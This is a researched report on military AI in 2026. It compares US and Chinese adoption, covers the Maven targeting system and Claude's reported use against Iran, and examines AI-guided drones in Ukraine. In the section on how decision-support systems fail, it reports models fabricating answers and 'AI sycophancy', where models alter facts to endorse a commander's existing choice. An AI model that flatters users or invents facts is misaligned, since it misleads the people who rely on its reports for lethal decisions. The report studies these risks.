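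Steckler expects a total war with a country like China to remove most of the barriers. Political resistance would probably disappear first and bureaucratic delay soon after. Commanders would drop old habits once they saw the harm those habits caused, as Ukraine's leaders did when they overcame their doubts about small, cheap drones. Ukraine has also cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks.

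Other barriers would remain even in an emergency. An emergency order cannot supply batteries, rare earth minerals or basic chips that the United States is not yet able to make in quantity, and reorganising units around new systems is complex however urgent the need. The United States had two years to prepare before entering the Second World War, but it still lost more B-29 bombers to engine problems than to enemy fire. A limited war may also create too little urgency. Troops in Iraq urgently requested vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths.

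For Taiwan, timing is the most serious part of this argument, because a campaign for the island might be decided before American forces had time to adapt. Ukraine has had years of fighting in which to do so. Delay would be less of a problem for software than for drones, because software needs no factories and an existing network can deliver it in days. Steckler accepts that software is easier to build and scale, but expects the same institutional inertia and problems fitting it into units.

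### Whether speed costs reliability

The January strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth has called obstacles to data sharing, testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", in remarks published in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A good argument for moving fast is that new models are usually more reliable than the ones they replace, so a year of testing can leave troops with a worse model for that year. Field use also exposes faults that a laboratory would miss. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that when something fails, "we simply stop using it".

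This approach works best for equipment that is cheap and fails visibly. An error in an intelligence summary is harder to spot than a drone crash, because a false statement may look as convincing as a true one. Kane and Chaudhry argue that fluent answers with precise coordinates make operators more likely to trust a model too much. They cite HalluLens, a test on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those figures come from a 2025 paper, so they are a poor guide to the error rates of models released in late 2026. The wide range is still a useful warning that a model that does well at one task may do badly at another that looks similar.

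Kane and Chaudhry also argue that hurried testing can backfire, because operators learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has found out where it fails. The warship captain who put off the software update is an example. Rushing can also delay a programme. The contractor for THAAD, a missile defence system that began testing in 1995, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused the system's years of failed tests. The Army did not field it until 2008.

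Both sides of the debate want to remove pointless delay, and Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of non-statutory barriers long overdue. They differ over whether the Pentagon can test models as fast as it now plans to field them. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its operational testing office by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent, which makes it harder to believe that it can check a model thoroughly within 30 days. Neither side directly compares models fielded quickly with models fielded slowly. Thirty days looks like a reasonable risk for an office assistant, but the case for speed in software that helps choose targets would be stronger if the Pentagon had expanded its testing staff.

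### What Chinese purchasing records show

China publishes no deadlines like the Pentagon's, so outsiders study what the PLA tries to buy. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees released a study of PLA purchasing notices. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the study. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have read thousands of similar documents. The table's 2025 notices come from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, and the others come from the House study.

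| Date of notice | Models named | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models for an office network, adaptable to local needs |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A training range for cyber operations |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen | Modelling of electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, on 16 Nvidia chips |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document drafting, analysis of flight paths and images |
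| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for developing a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and help with clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A training range for cyber operations |

Several of these notices call for models that run locally, and the one from May 2026 required all four families to work on an internal network with no internet access. Open-weight models suit this well, and the PLA can use them without the developer's continued cooperation. Security rules are another reason to run models locally. Researchers in one PLA intelligence and cyber unit judged outside models unsuitable for classified material and trained a domestic model to run entirely on military networks, according to Defense News' *Chinese military researchers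 tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). But somebody has to bring each new version onto the isolated network and set it up there.

The PLA seems to react quickly, since the March 2025 notice appeared about two months after DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention. But a notice only marks the start of a purchase. In both cyber range notices, the PLA asks for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". If the notices belong to the same project, the PLA was still trying to buy these capabilities more than a year later, though two units may simply have used similar wording.

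A notice records what a unit wants, which may never reach regular use. Contract awards are better evidence. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. These show that the PLA buys AI from many suppliers, but not whether the products worked or how many units have them. Haver (2025) concluded in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA had shown interest in generative AI for military intelligence, had designed systems and had "likely" bought some.

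The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, and McFaul and Bresnick of CSET say their documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption. The committees favour tighter restrictions on Chinese models in the United States, and McFaul and Bresnick favour tighter restrictions on American chips going to China. Both therefore have a reason to stress the threat, though the PLA itself wrote the notices. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China, as quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), says military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity" to put recent commercial breakthroughs into military systems, which concerns access rather than use.

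### Whether central direction makes China faster

The purchasing records give some support to the view that China can move faster than the United States. *Foreign Affairs* research, summarised in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, found that many of the PLA's requests set short development times that allow quick and fairly cheap trials. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* treats the PLA's use of prototypes and rapid timelines as a reason for the United States to reform its own purchasing. The House committees also reported that people linked to a PLA cyber unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but could not say what the visitors discussed.

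Chinese specialists give a much less flattering account. In July 2026, researchers from the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the same high command as the PLA, wrote that China's military models lagged considerably behind foreign ones. They found that the forces used AI mainly for support tasks such as answering questions and generating content, while offensive uses in real combat were still exploratory, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, which cited the South China Morning Post. The researchers also found that there were too few AI specialists in uniform and that experts hired from industry often lacked the military background to be useful in operations.

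These researchers were arguing for more investment in offensive AI, so they had a reason to emphasise weakness. Some evidence also suggests more advanced use. Chinese state television has reported that the air force uses a planning system in large exercises to help select targets, allocate weapons and order attacks, and that it has coordinated strikes by more than 100 tactical units. Use in an exercise is stronger evidence than a purchasing notice, but the broadcast was publicity and the system may not use a frontier model.

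The complaints about talent go back years. CSET collected Chinese experts' accounts of the obstacles to military AI from 59 articles published between 2020 and 2022. Lee's *Overtaking on the Curve?* described a well-funded system for developing AI alongside a PLA still struggling with institutional reform. China's leaders can order a university to train more specialists, but students still need years to learn both subjects.

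Data and experience are harder to obtain by order. The researcher Sophie Wushuang Yi says in Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) that the PLA is short of real operational data. Sam Bresnick of CSET says PLA leaders want AI advice on decisions partly because so few of their people have been in battle. This inexperience also makes it harder for them to recognise bad advice. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the PLA's official newspaper has warned of AI models that alter facts to match their users' biases.

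Central control can cause delay. Bresnick says China's leaders fear that AI could use or produce information at odds with Communist Party ideals, and do not want to lose control of it. An officer who needs political as well as technical approval to connect a model to data may wait longer than an American counterpart. We don't know how often this happens, because the PLA publishes less about its internal disputes than about what it buys.

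The two militaries may therefore face delays at different steps. China can put an open-weight model on an isolated office network without negotiating with the company that built it, and may do so about as quickly as the Pentagon updates GenAI.mil. The United States is stronger in operations, where it has recent combat experience, commanders who have used AI in war, and large stores of data, if it can organise them. If so, the American lead in fielded AI is smallest in office work and largest in running a military campaign.

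## Intelligence, targeting and command decisions

In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American planners relied on the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. It is the best-documented decision-support system, a type of software that gathers data and proposes targets, plans or priorities for people to approve. Every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs military operations) uses Maven to analyse intelligence, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

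### From sensor data to a strike

Maven's first function is to manage more data than analysts can review. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images, and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar does. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into Maven in 2024. In the war on Iran, the sources included radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven combines them on one map. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their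 time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Computer vision software then searches the images and draws a yellow box around anything that may be a target. This is an older and narrower kind of AI than a chatbot, trained to recognise types of object such as vehicles. The box means only that the pixels resemble something the software has learned to recognise, so an analyst still has to confirm what the object is.

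The language model used over Iran was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since moved to replace after a dispute with the company. A person familiar with Claude's military use told CBS News that its main task was to sift intelligence reports, summarise them and pick out patterns. A language model can also compare thousands of computer-vision detections over time and suggest what the enemy may be planning. The Washington Post reported that Maven, which included Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets.

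People then decide whether to attack. When an officer selects a target, Maven lists the aircraft and missiles within reach and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer chooses one, orders the attack and watches the result through the same software. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

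Needing fewer staff may be as useful as saving time. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the main targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had a staff of more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, but a headquarters that small would be much easier to move and hide.

### What set the pace over Iran

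CENTCOM says the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, hit over 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, put the total at nearly 2,000 in under 100 hours, in a statement quoted in CSIS's *$3.7 Billion*. Stanley later put the whole air campaign at 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after the tenth day.

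The figures for Maven's own capacity have a weaker source. They come from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the Pentagon and runs part of Project Maven. The journalist Katrina Manson interviewed the official for her book on the project.

| Figure | What it counts | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 in 24 hours | US targets struck | CENTCOM |
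| Nearly 2,000 in under 100 hours | US targets struck | Admiral Cooper |
| 13,000 in 38 days | US targets struck | Cameron Stanley |
| Under 100 a day | Targets processed before computer vision | Unnamed NGA official |
| 1,000 a day | Targets processed with computer vision | Unnamed NGA official |
| 5,000 a day | Targets processed with computer vision and Claude | Unnamed NGA official |

The campaign covered 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 342 a day. That is 7 per cent of the 5,000 a day that Maven could reportedly process with Claude, and about a third of what it could process with computer vision alone.

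Target processing therefore probably did not set the pace. Aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. CENTCOM also seems to have rationed its long-range missiles, which cost around $3.5 million each, until Iran's air defences were weak enough for aircraft to drop bombs costing less than $100,000. The coalition used 11,294 munitions in the first 16 days, over 5,000 of them in the first four, according to a count published by RUSI, a British defence think tank.

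The targets that American forces never hit support the same conclusion. NV's *Командующий войсками США на Ближнем Востоке считает, что бить по району Ормузского*, citing Axios, reports that Cooper said in July that a return to full-scale operations could destroy the 20 per cent of designated targets that Epic Fury had left standing. If the 13,000 targets were the other 80 per cent, planners had designated about 16,000 and still had more than 3,000 left when the campaign ended.

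People may also have been a bottleneck. CSIS notes that a new target must be identified, the identification checked, and an attack planned. The NGA official may have been counting targets that had passed only the first step. The first day's total is also weak evidence of Maven's speed, because American forces were working from a list that CENTCOM had drawn up long before. Manson herself cautioned in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that AI does not necessarily explain the 1,000 targets.

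Computing power could become a limit. At one point Maven's users went through about 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the small chunks of text that a language model reads or writes). CSIS's figures imply about 80,000 users, so each would have used about 250,000 tokens a day, as much as a heavy commercial user. Stanley said that the Pentagon's ability to keep up with this demand had replaced the adversary as his biggest fear.

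### Whether faster targeting wins wars

Palantir, the software company that builds Maven, makes a much larger claim for it. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has argued that cutting the "kill chain" (the steps from detecting a target to destroying it) from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

Steckler concludes that AI made American airstrikes much faster and more numerous without bringing strategic success or changing how America fights. He compares counting targets to counting sorties in Vietnam, a notoriously poor measure of progress. Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum in June that included a ceasefire, but American strikes resumed in July. After two weeks of bombing around the Strait of Hormuz, Cooper reportedly advised a halt because the targets there were "mostly exhausted" (Güngör, 2026, *CENTCOM chief advised halt of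 Iran strikes due to 'exhausted' targets*). Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that dared to use the strait in late November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

The best case for fast targeting comes from the first few days. Iran's missile and drone launches fell steeply in the first 100 hours, according to data compiled by Heinrichs in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire*, and by 25 March CENTCOM put the fall at over 90 per cent. Launchers destroyed early could not fire later, so speed probably protected American bases and Gulf cities. CSIS suggests that launches also fell partly because the strikes had disrupted Iran's command and because Iran may have chosen to save its remaining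 missiles.

Steckler's judgement is hard to dispute for the war with Iran, but faster targeting is worth more when destroying the targets is enough to win. The United States wanted Iran's leaders to give way, and no number of destroyed buildings could guarantee that. An invasion of Taiwan, by contrast, would depend on a limited number of ships, so sinking enough of them in time would defeat it.

### How decision-support systems fail

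On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that officials involved in the investigation described a series of preventable errors.

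The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. An analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. The order for an overwhelming opening attack then left little time to review targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians.

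Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to catch old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. Nobody has produced evidence that the software malfunctioned or that AI chose the school by itself. Officers seem to have relied on the software for a check it did not make. Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

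Militaries made such mistakes long before AI. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies current procedures can speed up such errors. If one target record in a thousand is badly wrong, a force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day can expect one such mistake that day, while a force that strikes 100 a day has ten days to notice it.

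Speed also makes it harder for people to disagree with the software. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the NGA's director said that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack and which to dismiss. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. People under such pressure are prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it. Stanley proposes having people and machines check each other for mistakes, but a person can check very little in 72 seconds.

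A correct detection can still lead to a bad decision. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven spotted a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, who lost an arm, says the three men inside were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) recounts the case and finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces began using it in December 2017. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes involved Maven, so the Somali record cannot show whether the software increased civilian harm.

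Language models may also invent answers. On HalluLens, the 2025 test that Kane and Chaudhry cite, some models made up details about nonexistent things up to 94 per cent of the time. This is a serious error in intelligence work, where an analyst may ask about an enemy unit that is only rumoured to exist. Grossman and Goldman (2026) point out in *From Data to Victory* that models became good at programming partly because good examples are plentiful and anyone can run the code to see if it works. High-quality data on war is scarce, and there is often no quick way to check an answer.

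A model may also give commanders the answers they want. Liu reports that on 9 June 2026 the PLA's official newspaper called this "AI sycophancy" and a severe threat to military decisions. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, which can teach a model to agree with its user. The newspaper warned that such a model would endorse obvious errors, ignore alternatives and support a choice the commander had already made. American headquarters face the same danger, but it may be greater in the PLA if junior officers are reluctant to contradict a superior, since the software could then remove one of the few sources of dissent.

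Enemies will cause other failures on purpose. Steckler recalls that US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable and plywood weapons, fake bunkers, smoke and cloaks that hide body heat. A decoy that fools the computer vision may go unnoticed at every later step, because the language model will summarise a false detection as fluently as a true one. A system with many kinds of sensor is harder to fool. A plywood launcher gives off no radio signals, for example, so an analyst who compares several sources has a good chance of recognising it as a decoy.

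### Chinese systems and "intelligentised" warfare

The PLA is preparing for what it calls "intelligentised" war. In its account of military progress, mechanisation gave armies engines and armour, informatisation linked them through digital networks, and intelligentisation adds AI to help the whole force see, decide and act. According to SpaceNews, a Pentagon official described the Chinese goal as the ability to attack large numbers of targets "swiftly and at scale", a description that would also fit Maven.

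Chinese military writers envision a large role for AI in command. In the journal *China Military Science*, Major General Zhu, who heads a PLA engineering university, proposed using algorithms to draw up the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that Zhu expects influence over people's minds to matter more than physical force. Other scholars in the same journal proposed that AI help commanders process information and develop their own plans. Their proposal is closer to the official position of Beijing, which has repeatedly said that AI should not replace people in battlefield decisions.

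The Chinese air force's strike-planning system, which state television showed in early August 2026, is the most detailed public example. Commanders in a large operation may have to choose from hundreds of targets and coordinate dozens of formations, according to Global Times' *Official documentary reveals PLA Air Force intelligent strike-planning system*, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to assign 20 formations to 20 targets, one each, without considering timing or fuel. The software passed a final test with live missiles and bombs, and state television says the air force now uses it in multiple missions.

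This software takes a set of possible targets and works out who should attack what and when. Most of Maven's work seems to be different, and Maven is best known for finding targets. Chinese researchers are also working on finding targets. *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026) reports on a research system in which AI agents analyse satellite images and work around problems without human help. Neither the software nor the research system has a public record in combat.

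Chinese planners pay as much attention to breaking an opponent's system as to building their own. A force that relies on shared data can lose much of its strength if its communications fail, even if most of its ships and aircraft survive. In another exercise in the same broadcast, an early-warning aircraft worked through decoys and heavy jamming, then directed an attack on a command node. The People's Armed Police researchers quoted by Segye Ilbo want China to build AI that can write code for attacks on an enemy's networks and command links. Steckler also cites reports that China is training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which involves corrupting enemy data, exploiting weaknesses in algorithms and striking data infrastructure.

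### What would differ in a war with China

The United States soon controlled the air over much of Iran and could switch to cheap bombs dropped from close range. Chinese air defences would probably rule that out early in a war over Taiwan, so American forces would need far more long-range missiles. CSIS's *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury Is the Most Fired* reports that the Navy used more than 850 Tomahawks in four weeks against Iran and warns that they remain a key weapon for a war in the western Pacific. If the supply of missiles limited the pace of strikes against Iran, it would limit the pace far more against China. A better AI model could still help choose the right target for each missile.

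Fast targeting would matter more against ships than it did against buildings, because ships move. A ship moving at 20 knots covers 37 kilometres in an hour, so an hour after its last sighting it could be anywhere in about 4,300 square kilometres of water. After five minutes, the area is only about 30 square kilometres. A fleet at that speed could cross the 130 kilometres from China to Taiwan in three and a half hours. In a 2025 exercise, one targeting cell using Maven cut the time from detection to attack from hours to minutes, according to Breaking Defense. Against an invasion fleet, a cut that large could decide whether a missile hits its target.

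That saving depends on a steady supply of data, which China would try to cut off. It could jam the links between sensors and headquarters, fill the strait with decoys and fire missiles at the bases where analysts work. Iran hit data centres in its region with far fewer weapons than China has. A system that combines 179 sources can survive the loss of a few, but its users may struggle to tell which of the remaining sources the enemy has tampered with. Staff used to Maven would also need to remember how to work without it.

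Grossman and Goldman's idea of "analytic superiority" suits this kind of war better than measuring the gap between models in months. They define it as the advantage a military gains from collecting data and building and using models while denying the enemy the same. They argue that a "good enough" model in service is more useful than a better one in a laboratory, and they criticise the Pentagon's January strategy for its attention to the newest frontier models. In their thought experiment, one side uses frontier models to support commanders and logistics in a distant war, while the other puts small models on soldiers' phones and links nearby phones directly. They leave open who would win, but the phones could keep working if a distant data centre stopped responding.

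A narrow lead in frontier models may matter little in targeting, at least at first. The largest reported gain in Maven's capacity, from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, came from computer vision, not a language model. Good Chinese open-weight models could also sort and summarise documents, as Claude reportedly does. However, these models would not give China Maven's data connections or trained users.

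China would face many of the same problems. American forces would jam its sensors and use decoys of their own. An early-warning aircraft that directs a whole battle would be an obvious target. The PLA would also be relying on planning software it had never used in a major war.

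## Drones and autonomous weapons

A drone has to run its AI on board, whereas a headquarters can use distant servers. Drones fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Many carry explosives and blow up on impact.

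The main weakness of radio-controlled drones is the radio link. Jammers drown out the signal between drone and pilot, so the drone crashes or drifts off course. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot may lose control just before the drone reaches its target. A hill or a building can also block the signal.

### What AI adds to a drone

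AI can take over some of the pilot's work when the link to the drone fails. Target recognition works like the computer vision in Maven, but it runs on the drone and follows a target as it moves. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025) found that the range of Ukrainian versions in combat had increased from 300 metres to about a kilometre.

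Last-mile guidance software flies a drone on its final approach to a target. The pilot finds the target on the screen and flips a switch, and the software draws a box around the target and takes control. One algorithm tracks the target while another flies the drone. If the drone locks on before it enters the jammed area, it can continue its attack even if jamming cuts its link to the pilot. A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine.

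Drones can also navigate without GPS by comparing camera images with satellite images stored on board. Some Ukrainian long-range drones use this method on routes of more than 1,000 waypoints, which planners draw to avoid Russian air defences. It works best at high altitude. A drone flying close to the ground has no comparable set of images to match against, and fog or recent destruction can disrupt the matching.

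The most ambitious use of AI in drones is to coordinate them as a swarm. Drones in a true swarm would share sensor data and divide targets among themselves, so that one person could direct hundreds of them.

### Why a small drone cannot carry a frontier model

Frontier models are far too big to run on an FPV drone. A common data-centre server with eight Nvidia H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10 kilowatts, while an FPV drone can lift only a few kilograms. The drone could connect to a remote model by radio, but it most needs the model's help when the enemy is jamming that link. Response time is also a problem. If a model took three seconds to answer, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would travel more than 80 metres before receiving the answer.

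Ukrainian developers therefore train small models for narrow jobs and run them on cheap chips, in modules about the size of a bar of soap. These models are less accurate, and Steckler reports that the best object-detection models for such hardware perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions. Extra sensors would help, but each one adds weight and drains the battery. Larger aircraft have more room, and Steckler thinks capable autonomy is close for the YFQ-44A, an unmanned jet designed to accompany piloted fighters.

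Training data is also scarce. Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, has over 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and the cars still need help from remote staff in difficult situations. No military has comparable data for a battlefield where it has not yet fought.

A lead in frontier models could help indirectly, since engineers can use the models to write guidance software or label training images. But the finished software runs on hardware that both sides can get. Russian drones have carried Nvidia's small Jetson processors, bought through grey-market suppliers, so controls on data-centre chips offer little protection against such drones.

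### What is in use and what is still a demonstration

Target recognition and navigation aids are now routine in Ukraine. DroneXL (2026) reports that last-mile guidance was standard across the country's FPV fleet by October 2025. That would be very fast growth, since in 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5 per cent of the roughly two million it built that year. Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that Ukraine wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have such guidance. Steckler is more cautious, writing in August 2026 that many FPV drones use some AI but most are only as good as their pilots. Both accounts could be accurate, because last-mile guidance takes over for the last few seconds and the pilot flies the rest of the mission.

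Swarms are much less mature. Bondar found only small-scale experiments in early 2025, and in January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a company that would profit from enthusiasm about swarms, said the state of swarming was "overstated". In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. People controlled the machines remotely.

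The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Last-mile guidance doesn't meet this definition because a person has already chosen the target. In mid-2026 CSIS concluded that nobody had fielded a drone that could handle a whole mission by itself, and that Russia's V2U had come closest. Yet in the same paper it described Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems", so the boundary is unclear even to specialists. DroneXL reports that Ukraine has people select the targets for its long-range drones because these drones spend hours over civilian areas.

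Automation has not yet saved much labour. A typical strike by a single FPV drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. Ukraine trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

### What guidance is worth

Bondar estimates that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The figures come from interviews rather than a controlled trial. Several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, though some of those companies sell the navigation modules. In early tests of The Fourth Law's module, the first ten launches all hit. This result is consistent with Bondar's range, since a module with a 75 per cent hit rate would hit ten times out of ten about 6 per cent of the time.

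To estimate what such an improvement is worth, suppose an FPV drone costs $500 and the true arrival rates are the midpoints of Bondar's ranges, 15 and 75 per cent. The cost of each arrival is the price of a drone divided by the share that arrive. Steckler puts the price of the guidance module at $300, but DroneXL gives about $70, so the table includes both.

| Drone | Price | Share that arrive | Cost per arrival |
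|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | $500 | 15% | about $3,330 |
| With $300 module | $800 | 75% | about $1,070 |
| With $70 module | $570 | 75% | $760 |
| No guidance, highly skilled pilot | $500 | 40% | $1,250 |

The $300 module pays for itself if it raises the arrival rate from 15 per cent to just 24 per cent, so the conclusion would hold even if Bondar's estimate were far off. The $500 price may be slightly high. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) prices a complete FPV drone with The Fourth Law's module at 18,500 hryvnias, about $450. A version with a thermal camera for night attacks costs 48,000 hryvnias, according to RazomUA's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*.

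The last row of the table uses the midpoint of the 30 to 50 per cent success rate that Bondar reports for highly skilled operators. A $300 module saves little money when the pilot is this skilled. Its main benefit is that an army needs fewer highly skilled pilots. Soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in a day or less, whereas FPV pilots need about three months to become minimally effective.

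Current guidance will usually get a drone to a tank, but often not to the weak point where a small charge would destroy it.

### Why factories may matter more than models

Guidance reduces the number of drones needed for 1,000 to reach their targets from about 6,670 to about 1,330. This has the same effect as a fivefold increase in production, but it cannot make up for a very small stock. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000, according to Scharre. Even if every Army drone reached its target, that would be 50,000 arrivals, compared with 600,000 for Ukraine at an arrival rate of 15 per cent. The comparison is rough, since many Ukrainian drones are for scouting and the United States is not fighting a land war on its own border, but better software could not close a gap that large.

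Chinese companies supply over 80 per cent of the world's commercial drones and 90 per cent of those sold in the United States. They also make many of the parts in other countries' drones. Some models on the Pentagon's list of approved drones contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because of limits on using Chinese components in weapons. American factory workers also earn roughly ten times as much as Ukrainian ones.

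Both armies in Ukraine use Chinese drone technology, according to Russia Matters' *Chinese Drone Tech Fuels Both Sides of Russia-Ukraine War* (2025). But China has banned sales of some key components to Ukraine. In a war over Taiwan, it could do the same to the United States when American factories most needed the parts.

The Pentagon launched Replicator in 2023 to build up its stock of drones. By the deadline in August 2025, the programme had delivered only hundreds of the thousands of systems the Pentagon had promised. Most were Switchblades, small attack drones that cost about $100,000 each, the price of 200 of the FPV drones in the example above. The Switchblade had also struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine. Replicator had no budget line of its own, so it depended on the armed services' money and contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft.

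The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has replaced Replicator. It started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon then requested about $54 billion for the 2027 financial year. A separate programme, Drone Dominance, commits over $1 billion to producing 340,000 drones by 2027. At about $2,900 each, they would cost nearly six times as much as the $500 drone. A Ukrainian drone won the programme's first competition with 99.3 points out of 100. It is controlled through a fibre-optic cable that it trails behind it, so it avoids radio jamming without any AI.

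The United States has had one quick success with LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. Its manufacturer, SpektreWorks, which may have as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and American forces were using LUCAS in combat against Iran less than a year later. The Pentagon can evidently move fast when it accepts a simple design from a small company. It is unknown whether SpektreWorks could produce LUCAS in the numbers that a war with China would require.

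### Whether drones level the field

Scharre argues in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States will not have the kind of lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth aircraft and precision weapons. Cheap drones need no special technology, so Washington cannot stop others from building them. Commercial AI spreads faster than armed forces can absorb it, so Scharre, like Horowitz, expects the advantage to go to whichever military adopts the technology best. Scharre thinks the American military is poorly positioned to do this because it has spent decades buying small numbers of expensive weapons.

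Iran is his main example. It launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in 39 days, and damaged or destroyed at least eight American aircraft. A $4 million Patriot missile costs more than 100 times as much as the $35,000 Shahed drone it shoots down.

The cost argument is convincing, although better production could weaken it. The Merops interceptor, a small drone that hunts other drones, costs around $15,000, less than half of Scharre's price for a Shahed. The aircraft losses are weaker evidence because, by Scharre's own account, missiles rather than drones destroyed an E-3 radar plane worth $300 million and hit five refuelling aircraft. Iran did not need advanced AI for any of this. Its campaign shows that cheap mass production can hurt a stronger military, but it does not show whether AI narrows the gap between stronger and weaker militaries.

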